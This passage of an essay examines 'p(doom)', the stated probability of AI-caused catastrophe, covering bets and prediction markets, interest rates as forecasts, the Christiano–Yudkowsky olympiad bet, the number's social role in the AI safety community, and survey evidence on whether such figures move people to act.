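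Sellers have a different problem, which is that their money is tied up for years. Someone certain that humanity will survive can buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 in ten years. If they could earn 5% a year elsewhere, that dollar is worth only 61 cents today, so they will bet against extinction only when the extinction contract costs more than 39 cents. If a few enthusiasts bid it up to 30 cents to make a point, even a trader with no fear of doom has no incentive to bring the price down. Traders might also buy in the hope of selling after the next AI scare, in which case the price would reflect their guesses about the mood of other traders, as in Keynes's beauty contest.

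Tying up money for years distorts prices even on questions far more ordinary than extinction. Commenters on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) discussed a market on Manifold, where people trade with play money. One trader had pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, which "seems like a steal", but complained that the money would be stuck for years. The remedies discussed included small interest-free loans, borrowing against long-term positions and a fee on idle cash. Any of these would help sellers of an extinction contract, but a buyer who turned out to be right would still not be alive to collect.

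Forecasters can instead bet on what will happen if humanity survives, which leaves someone to pay. In one thinly traded market, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, traders bet on whether Yudkowsky would then concede his mistake. It stood at 46% in December 2025, though it doesn't close until 2300.

### Looking for doom in interest rates

If a bet on doom is a loan, the loan market might already contain a forecast of doom. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *AGI and the EMH* that it should. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors collectively know.) People who expect to be either much richer or dead in the future have less reason to save, so lenders will demand more interest. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that the effect should reach even assets with no direct connection to AI, such as American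 government bonds.

A simplified textbook formula shows how large the effect might be:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *γg* + *h*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer, and *h* is the annual chance of extinction. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and *γ* equal to 1, the rate is 3%. If people came to expect AI to raise growth to 10%, the rate would rise to 11%. If they instead expected a 20% chance of extinction over the next 30 years and no extra growth, *h* would be 0.7% and the rate would rise only to 3.7%. Even a 50% chance would raise it only to 5.3%.

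In January 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues took this to mean that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were radically underestimating how soon it would come. Their method has a big advantage over an extinction contract because investors who disagree with the market can profit while everyone is still alive. A 30-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment at the end loses about 26% of its value when its real interest rate rises by one percentage point. Someone who expected other investors to start taking the prospect of transformative AI seriously could bet against such bonds and collect as soon as they did.

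Interest rates, though, are a poor measure of p(doom). An increase of 0.7 points could come from a government deficit or a change in central-bank policy, and a much larger increase might mean that investors expected paradise. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet of Caplan's that also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether for better or worse, so he wins $5,000 if there is a sufficiently dramatic change in either direction by the end of 2044. Caplan judges whether it has happened.

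The link between AI and interest rates is also less certain than the formula suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI gives people more of what they already buy, they can afford to save less. If it creates something new, such as a treatment that adds thirty healthy years, they may want to save more to pay for it. People who fear doom may not behave as the formula assumes either, for the same reason that they don't run up debts.

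Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds a separate reason for interest rates to rise. In this model, AI takes over work that people used to do, and a household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households compete to build wealth before then, which pushes one-year interest rates to 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Low rates therefore count against the idea that investors expect transformative AI soon, but a rise wouldn't show that they had begun to expect doom, because rates rise in the model even if nobody fears extinction.

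### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the olympiad

Bettors can avoid all these difficulties by choosing an event they would survive. Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky did so after a long argument in November 2021 about how suddenly AI would become powerful. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

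Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money, and Christiano calculated how much. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%, so a win would earn him one "bit", meaning that observers who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% against Yudkowsky's 84%, a ratio of 1.1.

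More unusually, Christiano wrote down in advance how losing the bet would change his other beliefs. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in what AI can do, from 30% to perhaps 50%. If AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would still raise them, but by less.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, by solving the first five of the six problems. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), prediction markets had given gold a low probability that year, as had the tournament's superforecasters. A reader of Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the result and that the Manifold market resolved to yes.

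Shortly before the contest, in a comment preserved with *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained why his number might be too low. He thought he had overestimated how hard the tasks in his own field were, a common mistake, as he had been to the olympiad himself. In 2021 he had first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate within the week just by looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He didn't think this was the whole explanation, because public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had also imagined gold going to a traditional theorem-proving program in a year with convenient problems, but the winners were general-purpose language models working without tools.

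It is a separate question whether the medal justified a big update. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the draw of problems was unlucky, because the five that the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already do, and the sixth was far harder than anything it had done. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* treats the general-purpose methods as much bigger news than the medal. Both points are about how AI won the medal, which a yes-or-no bet doesn't record.

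The larger weakness is that this wasn't the question the two men cared about. Christiano called it "mostly just a brute test" of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. They had looked for a claim that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clean one that would resolve "before the end of days". For example, Christiano thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky did that the world economy would double within four years at some point before any catastrophe. He offered to bet on it, but Yudkowsky would have won only once catastrophe looked too close for four more years of growth. Their forecasts differ most about the period just before a catastrophe, when settling a bet would be least useful.

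### Marcus's open offers

Gary Marcus has used wagers mainly to challenge people who he thinks are overselling AI. When Elon Musk suggested in 2022 that artificial general intelligence would probably exist by 2029, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) publicised a bet against it that had started at $100,000. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it wouldn't. Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* recounts how the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million.

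Musk didn't reply. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus wrote that 93% of participants in a prediction market, himself included, expected Musk to ignore the bet. He added that he wouldn't have taken it in Musk's place either, because the claim was almost certainly untrue. At the end of August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of the following year. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, says he offered to bet another million and again heard nothing. Musk's silence hasn't stopped him from making predictions or newspapers from printing them, though by Tabarrok's reasoning it ought to be embarrassing. Because people can decline bets, offering them won't reduce the supply of bullshit by much.

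Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus in December 2024. They listed ten tasks, including following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, producing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

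At those odds Brundage breaks even only if he has a 91% chance of winning. Forecasters gave him 17% in January 2025, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Marcus expects to gain as long as he thinks AI has less than a 91% chance of succeeding, so his acceptance is compatible with almost any view less confident than Brundage's. This is why Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The stakes are also lower than they look, because each man has promised to donate his own sum whoever wins, and the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

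In September 2026 Marcus put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero". This is his own score, and a harsh one, given that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem the same month. A panel of judges will decide the bet. Neither man has staked anything on whether AI will be safe, and someone who thinks AI will soon be able to write a Pulitzer-calibre book can also think it will be perfectly safe.

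### How far one lost bet should move anyone

People who bet against fast AI progress have not done well. Christiano lost his bet. Matthew Barnett and a partner named Tamay offered even odds that AI would pass at most one milestone on a list by the start of 2026. By February 2025, traders in the market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?* gave them an 8% chance of winning.

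It is hard to find anyone whose p(doom) changed because of a bet. Yudkowsky's account of his losses in 2016 includes a joke about Caplan's luck but no revised estimate. In 2026, Caplan acknowledged that AI had developed much faster since his first bet than most people expected, but he still responded to the idea of extinction by AI with "Bah!" Christiano doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he made the updates he promised.

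The result should probably change an observer's estimate only slightly. An observer who trusts Christiano and Yudkowsky equally would average their p(doom)s of about 50% and 95% to get 72.5%. If the olympiad result makes Yudkowsky twice as credible, the average rises to 80%. But one reader of Christiano's post thought a factor of two was far too strong, since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and proposed about 1.05 instead. Christiano largely agreed and moved his original rule into a footnote. With a factor of 1.05, the observer's estimate rises from 72.5% to 73%. Yudkowsky would need about 14 such wins in a row to double his weight, and the two men had argued at length to find even one suitable question.

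Michael Vassar, who took the other side of a $500 bet described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, asked his opponent by email how winning such bets could get people to update their beliefs. Christiano's practice of writing down before the result how much he would update is the best answer so far, because others can then hold him to it. He did this for his timelines and for the chance of a hard takeoff, but he didn't say how a gold medal would affect his p(doom).

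## Whether the number works as a mark of status and membership

Losing a bet may do little to change someone's p(doom), because many people don't use the number mainly as a forecast. Some critics think they use it to show who they are and which group they belong to. Kevin Roose's *New York Times* article described it as an icebreaker among technology workers in San Francisco, a purpose it can serve even if it's inaccurate.

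Yudkowsky thinks the custom of swapping numbers about AI is older than the term "p(doom)". In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he says p(doom) fills "the same psychological role" as the AI timelines that people used to swap at parties. One participant suspected that Yudkowsky had helped start the custom himself with a 2022 April Fools' Day essay that measured humanity's chances in log-odds. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about changing the odds and never gave an absolute number. Another participant remembered people in the San Francisco Bay Area "annoyingly and unproductively" asking for each other's p(doom) before the essay came out.

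### A small world with its own institutions

The most systematic study of the people who exchange these numbers is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members draw on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future) and the study of existential risk.

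Ahmed and her colleagues look at four areas where this community recruits people and produces claims about AI: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. The student's friends, career and beliefs about AI all come from one community, so disagreeing with it could mean losing friends or work.

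In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says that people in the field post research on forums without peer review and build on each other's work very quickly. They also have their own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, which supply the press and policymakers with statistics on how many people think AI will kill everyone. Ahmed doesn't see this as an abuse, since other movements have long used such institutions in the same way. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly says that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

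Ahmed has met people who wore effective altruism merchandise but said they didn't really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. She said the same thing came up in a recent *New Yorker* article, presumably Andrew Marantz's *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, a portrait of the Bay Area scene from March 2024. But she also found most of her interviewees very earnest, and thought many were looking for somewhere to discuss the subject without being stigmatised. This counts against the cruder charge that people state a frightening number only to impress their friends.

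*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the study by Ahmed and her colleagues as an ethnography. It credits them with showing that close-knit networks and shared jargon give the community influence, that its members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and that they risk becoming an intellectual monoculture. A mark of membership would be useful under these conditions. If employers and funders rely on reputation, a newcomer benefits from showing quickly that they take the danger from AI seriously.

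The study doesn't establish that a p(doom) works as a badge of status and membership. Ahmed and her colleagues asked how the community develops and sustains itself, and did not try to measure what a person gains or loses by giving a particular number. They also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, including the "AI ethics" researchers who concentrate on present-day harms. Without a comparison, it is hard to say whether people in AI safety depend on jargon and reputation more than economists or surgeons do. Ahmed's interviews may not settle this either, because Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes her research on how alignment researchers work as a separate project. She also criticises the field she observes, complaining that its leading figures never have to say what the world stands to lose if they are wrong.

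### A badge with a number on it

Yudkowsky's comparison of p(doom) to "some sort of weird astrological sign" implies that people use the answer to categorize someone and treat them accordingly, without asking for the evidence behind it. People do the same when they learn that a new acquaintance is a Scorpio.

Isaac King calls p(doom) a "shibboleth", a password a group uses to recognise its members. He complains that people worried about AI celebrate whenever somebody in power uses the term, and that some give a high figure to show which side they are on. Their opponents reply with "doomer", which lumps together people with different arguments, so that critics can dismiss them all as soon as one says something silly. King accepts that such signals can do good by making people feel at home, but thinks the possible end of humanity is the worst subject for them.

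King's most vivid evidence is a Twitter post he remembers seeing but couldn't find again. It said, roughly, that a p(doom) that is too low can now get you barred from the effective altruists' cuddle pile. A half-remembered joke shows that somebody thought there was a norm worth mocking, but not that anybody has been excluded for giving a low number.

Public tables of p(doom) figures provide better evidence. Some list Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at "above 0%". Altman had said that the risk was big enough to take seriously, and Hassabis that it was worth researching very carefully. As forecasts, these entries rule out almost nothing, since they fit anything from one chance in a billion to near certainty. But they do show that both men belong with the people who take the danger seriously, unlike Marc Andreessen, whose entry is 0%. The term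 is even used without a number, as when the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom) Records in 2024.

Swapping figures can also make people think they agree when they may not. A participant in the LessWrong discussion imagines two people at a Bay Area house party who tell each other the average of some set of numbers. Both say "seven" and assume they agree, though their sets may have no number in common. Before the exchange, they at least knew they knew nothing about each other's numbers. The same participant avoids putting figures in LessWrong posts because about half the comments would then discuss the figure and ignore the post's point.

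Even as a badge, the number is informative, because a badge works only if it tells people something about the speaker. The leaders at the 2026 summit gave a median of 25% and the typical AI researcher gives 5%, so anyone who says 40% is more likely to have come from the first group. That person may have chosen 40% to fit in, or may have joined the group because they already believed it, and a listener can't tell which from the number alone.

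The term may also have spread for reasons that have little to do with status. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that the main cause was anxiety, and that tribalism was only one of the behaviors anxiety could drive. A frightened person may ask everyone they meet for a number simply to find out how worried they should be.

### Who gets ignored

A badge becomes more harmful when people use it to decide whom to listen to. In the same discussion, one critic says people often tell each other to ignore anyone whose p(doom) is too high or too low. The critic calls this "evaporative cooling", after the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape. If the members who disagree most leave a group, or the others stop listening to them, the remaining opinions become more alike.

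Suppose eight people talk to each other regularly. Four of them put the risk at 1%, 2%, 3% and 10%, and the other four at 60%, 80%, 90% and 90%. The average of all eight is 42%. Then each half decides that the other half isn't worth listening to. Members of the first group now hear an average of 4%, and members of the second hear 80%. Everyone now hears a much narrower range of estimates, though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything about AI.

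Some people do judge others by the number they give. *In partial defence of p(doom)* expresses a low opinion of AI company employees who say less than 1%. Liron Shapira has described figures like 0.1% as outside "the galaxy of saneness", which drew the reply that sanity is a property of how people form beliefs, not of the beliefs themselves. The reply is a good one, because if one person reaches 20% by copying a friend and another reaches 0.1% after a year's careful study, a listener who dismisses low numbers will trust the person who copied.

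But neither example shows anyone being ignored. Shapira keeps inviting guests from outside his camp and argues with them for an hour or more, and the other writer is willing to explain the arguments. When someone hears a figure and walks away, there is little record of it to quote.

Public tables make it easier to sort people into camps because they put figures with different meanings in one column. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving can both appear as "50%", although they were answering different questions. The tables also list journalists who report on the dispute, including Roose at 5–15%, so a reader who suspects a reporter of bias can look up a number to confirm it.

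### Ten opinions worth six

People who keep listening to each other can still mislead outsiders, because their opinions stop being independent. Suppose ten people separately put the risk at 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 43% and 60%, an average of 20%. They then tell each other their figures, and each moves halfway towards the average. The average is still 20%, but the answers now range from 11% to 40%.

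An outsider then surveys the group and treats the answers as ten independent judgments. The standard error, which estimates how far an average might be off by chance, is 3 percentage points, down from 6 for the original answers. The group looks twice as certain as before, though its members have learned only each other's opinions. If they all moved the whole way to the average, the outsider would hear "20%" ten times and might report that the experts had reached a consensus.

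The average can also shift if people answer in turn. Suppose the first person gives an independent figure, and each later person gives a figure halfway between their own guess and the average of those they have heard. With two people, as in Max Harms's bean jar, the first opinion gets three-quarters of the weight in the final average. With ten people, the first gets 35% and the tenth gets 5%. If all ten are equally good at guessing, the result is only about as reliable as the average of six independent guesses. In most groups, the best-known person speaks first, so their opinion would get the most weight.

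Deference to other people's views can move an estimate a long way. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on AI won a Nobel prize, puts the risk above 50% on his own view but at 10% to 20% after adjusting for what others think. He hasn't explained the arithmetic. If he took a weighted average of 50% and the typical AI researcher's 5%, he gave other people's views between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the weight, which is a lot of deference for someone of his standing.

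Hinton's two figures are useful for different purposes. A minister who can consult only one scientist should want the adjusted figure, which includes what Hinton has learned from his colleagues. A researcher polling fifty scientists should want the unadjusted one, because the poll will already include the colleagues' views. Averaging Hinton's adjusted 15% with a colleague's 5% gives 10%, whereas using his unadjusted 50% gives 27.5%. Readers can't properly use a headline figure of "10–20%" for either purpose unless they know which kind it is.

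Independent thinking is hard to separate from copying others. One reader told Harms that people adjusting an estimate may also weigh other comparisons, such as what happened to the Neanderthals when they met humans, or how the first governments with standing armies avoided coups. Some of that thinking is independent, and a poll of first impressions alone would miss it.

Some people in the field try to keep their opinions independent of each other's. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts, between March 2023 and February 2024, to answer as far as possible from their own model of the world without deferring to others. Their answers suggested that the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer. Seventeen interviews can't rule out a monoculture, especially since the interviewer chose people who were already in the field, but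 they are a reason not to assume that people who give the same number agree about AI.

The LessWrong user who posted Yudkowsky's objections thinks people who don't have time to study AI risk can reasonably adopt the rough consensus of a group they trust, but warns against using that consensus to decide which ideas are acceptable to discuss. However, nobody can tell how many independent opinions the consensus contains. Harms compares the situation to a fire alarm that everyone ignores because nobody else is moving.

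The best quantitative evidence of deference comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study, in which both sceptics and worried participants expected to be swayed if their own peers changed their minds. The researchers never observed this. People also seem to defer only within their own group, since the two camps barely changed each other's views.

### Numbers and trust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that quantification is often a substitute for personal trust, and that officials adopt strict numerical methods when powerful outsiders doubt their judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed detailed rules for weighing the costs and benefits of dams while rival agencies and other opponents were attacking its decisions. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, could rely more on their own discretion.

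Porter's theory fits the public use of p(doom) quite well. Researchers in a small field with strange-sounding fears want politicians who don't know them to listen, and a percentage sounds less like a personal opinion than "I'm frightened". But the Corps' figures could substitute for trust because the engineers followed rules in calculating them. A hostile senator could ask how they had valued a flooded farm and get someone else to repeat the calculation. Hardly anyone could repeat the reasoning behind a typical p(doom). A politician who doesn't trust Hinton's judgment has no reason to trust his 10–20%, so the figure can't substitute for that trust.

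In Porter's account, people who know and trust each other have less need of formal numbers because they can rely on shared judgment. The AI safety community is by all accounts close-knit, so it is odd that its members exchanged p(doom)s for years before outsiders took any interest. One explanation is that they use the figure as a badge. Another is that they belong to a movement that puts probabilities on everything, including whether they will go to a party that evening, and they treat doom the same way. Porter's theory gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

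In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens study a related process, commensuration, which means expressing different things in a common unit. They argue that it turns differences of kind into differences of amount. This makes comparison much easier, but it also hides whatever the unit doesn't measure. For example, one researcher may fear a sudden takeover and another a slow loss of influence. If they give their estimates as 60% and 30%, the numbers show that the first thinks doom is twice as likely, but not that the two expect different kinds of doom.

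A common unit also lets people rank each other. Anyone can see that 90% is more than 40%, whereas it is hard to tell whether a fear of engineered viruses is more extreme than a fear of runaway machines. People can then compete to sound more serious or more level-headed than their peers, and listeners can label somebody a moderate or an extremist without knowing what they believe.

Other critics object that forecasts sound impersonal, but this fits p(doom) poorly because few statistics are more personal. A blog post, *Prediction as a way of foreclosing the future* (2022), applies an article by Sun-Ha Hong to people who study existential risk from AI. Hong writes that technology, "allegedly impersonal" and neutral, now carries the old promise that humanity can plan its future. With p(doom), however, people ask "What's *your* p(doom)?", and the tables attach each figure to a name and often to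 a photograph. Readers are unlikely to forget that a person chose the number, but they may well give too much weight to who chose it.

### A way to challenge the famous

Numbers can also weaken a hierarchy. When a senior figure says only that the risk is "serious", a student can't show that the claim is mistaken. If the senior figure says 95%, the student can ask for the reasoning behind it, point out that two steps are inconsistent, or report that a panel of forecasters gave a very different estimate. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's objections, one participant calls him overconfident about the chance of an AI takeover, and nobody treats the remark as an offence.

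The Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made the boldest attempt to encourage such challenges. In 2022 it published the probabilities behind its grants and offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis changed those probabilities enough. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control of AI at 15% if somebody developed AGI by 2070. An entrant could win by persuading the fund to lower this to 7% or raise it to 35%. The rules required no degree or job in the field.

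The prize would have made little sense if the fund had only called the risk "serious", because nobody could have said how far an essay had to move the fund's view. It is the strongest example of powerful people using a number to invite outsiders to disagree with them. FTX went bankrupt that year and the fund dissolved, so nobody learned how willing the fund was to pay people for proving it wrong.

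Ahmed and her colleagues, by contrast, list prizes among the four mechanisms that hold the community together, and Ahmed says that their research began with the Future Fund. Both readings can be right. An unknown critic could have won half a million dollars, but only by persuading the fund to change its probabilities. The fund also directed entrants to three forums where the community already did most of its arguing. An entrant who thought that nobody should assign a probability to extinction would have had no threshold to meet.

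### An experiment nobody has run

Researchers could test the badge theory fairly cheaply by giving several hundred people in the field the same essay on AI risk, telling half that its author's p(doom) is 2% and half that it is 60%, and asking how good the argument is. Some difference in the ratings would be reasonable, since a figure that seems absurd is weak evidence that its author reasons badly. So the essay should also contain a few claims that readers can check for themselves, such as a calculation with a mistake in it. If readers whose own p(doom) is 50% find the mistake when told the author's is 2%, but miss it when told the author's is 60%, they are using the number to decide whom to scrutinise.

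A second test would check whether people adjust their p(doom) to suit those around them. Researchers would ask a random half of a group for their figure in confidence, and the other half for a figure that colleagues will see with their names attached. If people give the figure only as a forecast, the two sets of answers should be similar. If they also use it to fit in, the public answers should cluster more closely or shift towards whatever the group admires. No such experiment appears to have been published, though the organisers of a conference on AI risk could run one at registration.

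## Whether the number moves people to act or detaches them from the danger

Even when nobody uses p(doom) as a badge, it could do harm by letting people discuss the end of the world without feeling its seriousness. Someone who has settled on "20%" can give that answer whenever the subject comes up and may do nothing further. People who defend giving a number expect it to move others to act, because a percentage can shock those who no longer react to the words "serious risk". Both views could be right if the number alarms people who are new to it but soothes those who have repeated it for years.

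The best-known evidence for detachment comes from research on nuclear strategists and on people's reactions to mass suffering, not from research on AI.

### Speaking calmly about nuclear war

In 1984 Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, attended a summer workshop on nuclear weapons taught by defence specialists, then stayed for a year at a university centre on arms control. Her 1987 article *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* describes likeable people whose vocabulary helped them discuss the deaths of millions without visible distress. They called a bomb "clean" if it released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation, and dead civilians "collateral damage".

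Cohn learned the strategists' language so that they would take her seriously. She enjoyed speaking it, and noticed that she was becoming less frightened of nuclear war. She also found that she could no longer say what she had come to say. The strategists' closest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which describes a balance between weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist instead of an expert.

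Cohn's point about euphemism doesn't apply to p(doom). "Doom" isn't a soothing word, and the strategists' jargon let them avoid talking about corpses, whereas p(doom) is about everybody dying or losing their future. Her point about fluency fits better. People who open a workshop by sharing their p(doom)s are probably having the kind of fun Cohn had, and it may calm them as it calmed her. Also, someone who puts the risk at 1% but thinks no company has the right to impose even that on people who never agreed to it can't express that objection as a percentage.

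But Cohn didn't measure what the strategists she studied did, and calm language doesn't prevent action. Arms-control negotiators used much the same vocabulary, and in the year her article appeared, America and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles.

### Deaths too many to feel

The psychologist Paul Slovic studies psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep up with the size of a tragedy. In one experiment he ran with colleagues, people valued a programme that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp less when the camp held 250,000 refugees than when it held 11,000. In another experiment, donors gave more than twice as much to a named seven-year-old girl in Mali as to a cause described with statistics about millions of hungry people.

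These results are about the number of victims. A p(doom) for extinction is the chance of losing a fixed number of people, about 8 billion. Numbing predicts that people will react too weakly to extinction, since nobody can feel 8 billion deaths as eight times worse than 1 billion, but they would react that way whether or not anyone had mentioned a percentage.

A less famous experiment by Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor tested something much closer to p(doom). They asked forensic clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit an act of violence, but only 21% refused when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The likely reason is that "20 out of every 100" makes people picture twenty violent men, while "20%" makes them picture one man who probably won't be violent.

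A 10% chance of extinction may likewise make people picture the world surviving. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) is a column about whether to bother with a pension. Its summary line puts the odds of human survival at "almost 90 per cent" and advises readers to make the most of it. This is a good reason to choose the format carefully, but not to give up numbers, because the clinicians who took Mr Jones more seriously had also been given a number.

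### Forecasting something people can change

The fatalism argument is that a bare percentage makes AI doom sound like rain in a weather forecast, which the forecaster can't prevent. People who give p(doom)s often can do something about AI, because they build it, regulate it or vote for those who do. If an engineer said that the bridge she was building had a 10% chance of collapsing, listeners would want to know why she was still building it.

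One reply is that hardly anybody can, like the engineer, change the risk much by their own choices. A researcher whose whole career would lower the risk from 20% to 19.9999% can accurately say "20%" both before and after choosing that career. Another is that someone can give an honest forecast and still work to prevent the bad outcome. A surgeon who gives a patient a 30% chance of dying on the table has already assumed she will do her best, and nobody takes the figure to mean that she has given up.

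Both replies work for individuals, but groups have much more influence. If 100,000 people could each lower the risk by that same 0.0001 of a percentage point, together they could halve it, from 20% to 10%. If they all treat the 20% as fixed and do nothing because their own contributions are tiny, it stays at 20%. Even one person's share is worth having, since lowering the chance of 8 billion deaths by one in a million saves an expected 8,000 lives.

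A published forecast can also change the risk it describes. Suppose the risk is 40% if nobody responds, and each percentage point in the published figure prompts enough effort to remove half a point. Publishing 40% would lower the risk to 20%, making the forecast look alarmist, while publishing 20% would lower it only to 30%, making the forecast look complacent. Only a forecast of about 27%, the solution of *p* = 40 − *p*/2, would match the resulting risk. If a high figure made people despair instead, publishing it would raise the risk. So a forecaster would need to know how people react to the number before choosing it.

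Some people who give numbers try to avoid fatalism by adding that the outcome depends on what people do. At a summit in October 2026, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. He added, "It depends on what we do next", and urged companies to slow their largest training runs. *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone whose own figure is only a few percent, argues that people must do more "whatever the numbers are precisely" because the outcome is up to them.

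That holds for a few percent and for the 30% the post attributes to a philosopher friend, but not for every number. One reader replied that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was about 1 in 10 million, and at that level the same money would be better spent on most other good causes.

### An evening at Harvard

There is very little direct evidence on whether any of this changes what people do. One attempt to measure the effect of a public discussion took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026, when Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections collected beforehand from academics and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

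*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event. The survey asked them to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

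This sounds like a jump of 20 points, but a median that can take only seven values has to jump or stay put. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 went up, 6 went down and 54 didn't move. Newcomers moved most:

| How much they already knew about the arguments | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
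| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of about two people. The share who agreed *strongly* rose from 73% to 85%, so some people who already agreed came to agree more strongly.

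The audience was not representative of the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate on arrival was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who were asked a similar question without the "unimpeded" condition. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement about priorities, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The results include only half of the roughly 180 people in the room, and the speaker is a co-author of the study. Some attendees may also have felt obliged to give the speaker a higher number, though the polling was anonymous.

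The results count slightly against detachment, since this audience was keener to do something about extinction after an hour of talk about its probability. But everybody had given a number beforehand, so the results can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the arguments. Ticking "strongly agree" is also weak evidence that someone will act. A better study would give half the audience the arguments alone and the other half the same arguments with a percentage, then compare how many people in each half had written to their representative a month later.

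The exact number seems to matter little for this kind of support. Before the talk, 43% of respondents put the risk below 40%, but only 7% declined to call the risk a global priority. At least a third of the sample must therefore have given one of the lower estimates and still supported making it a priority, as one would expect under the threshold rule when the action requires nothing of them.

### Dividing a budget among disasters

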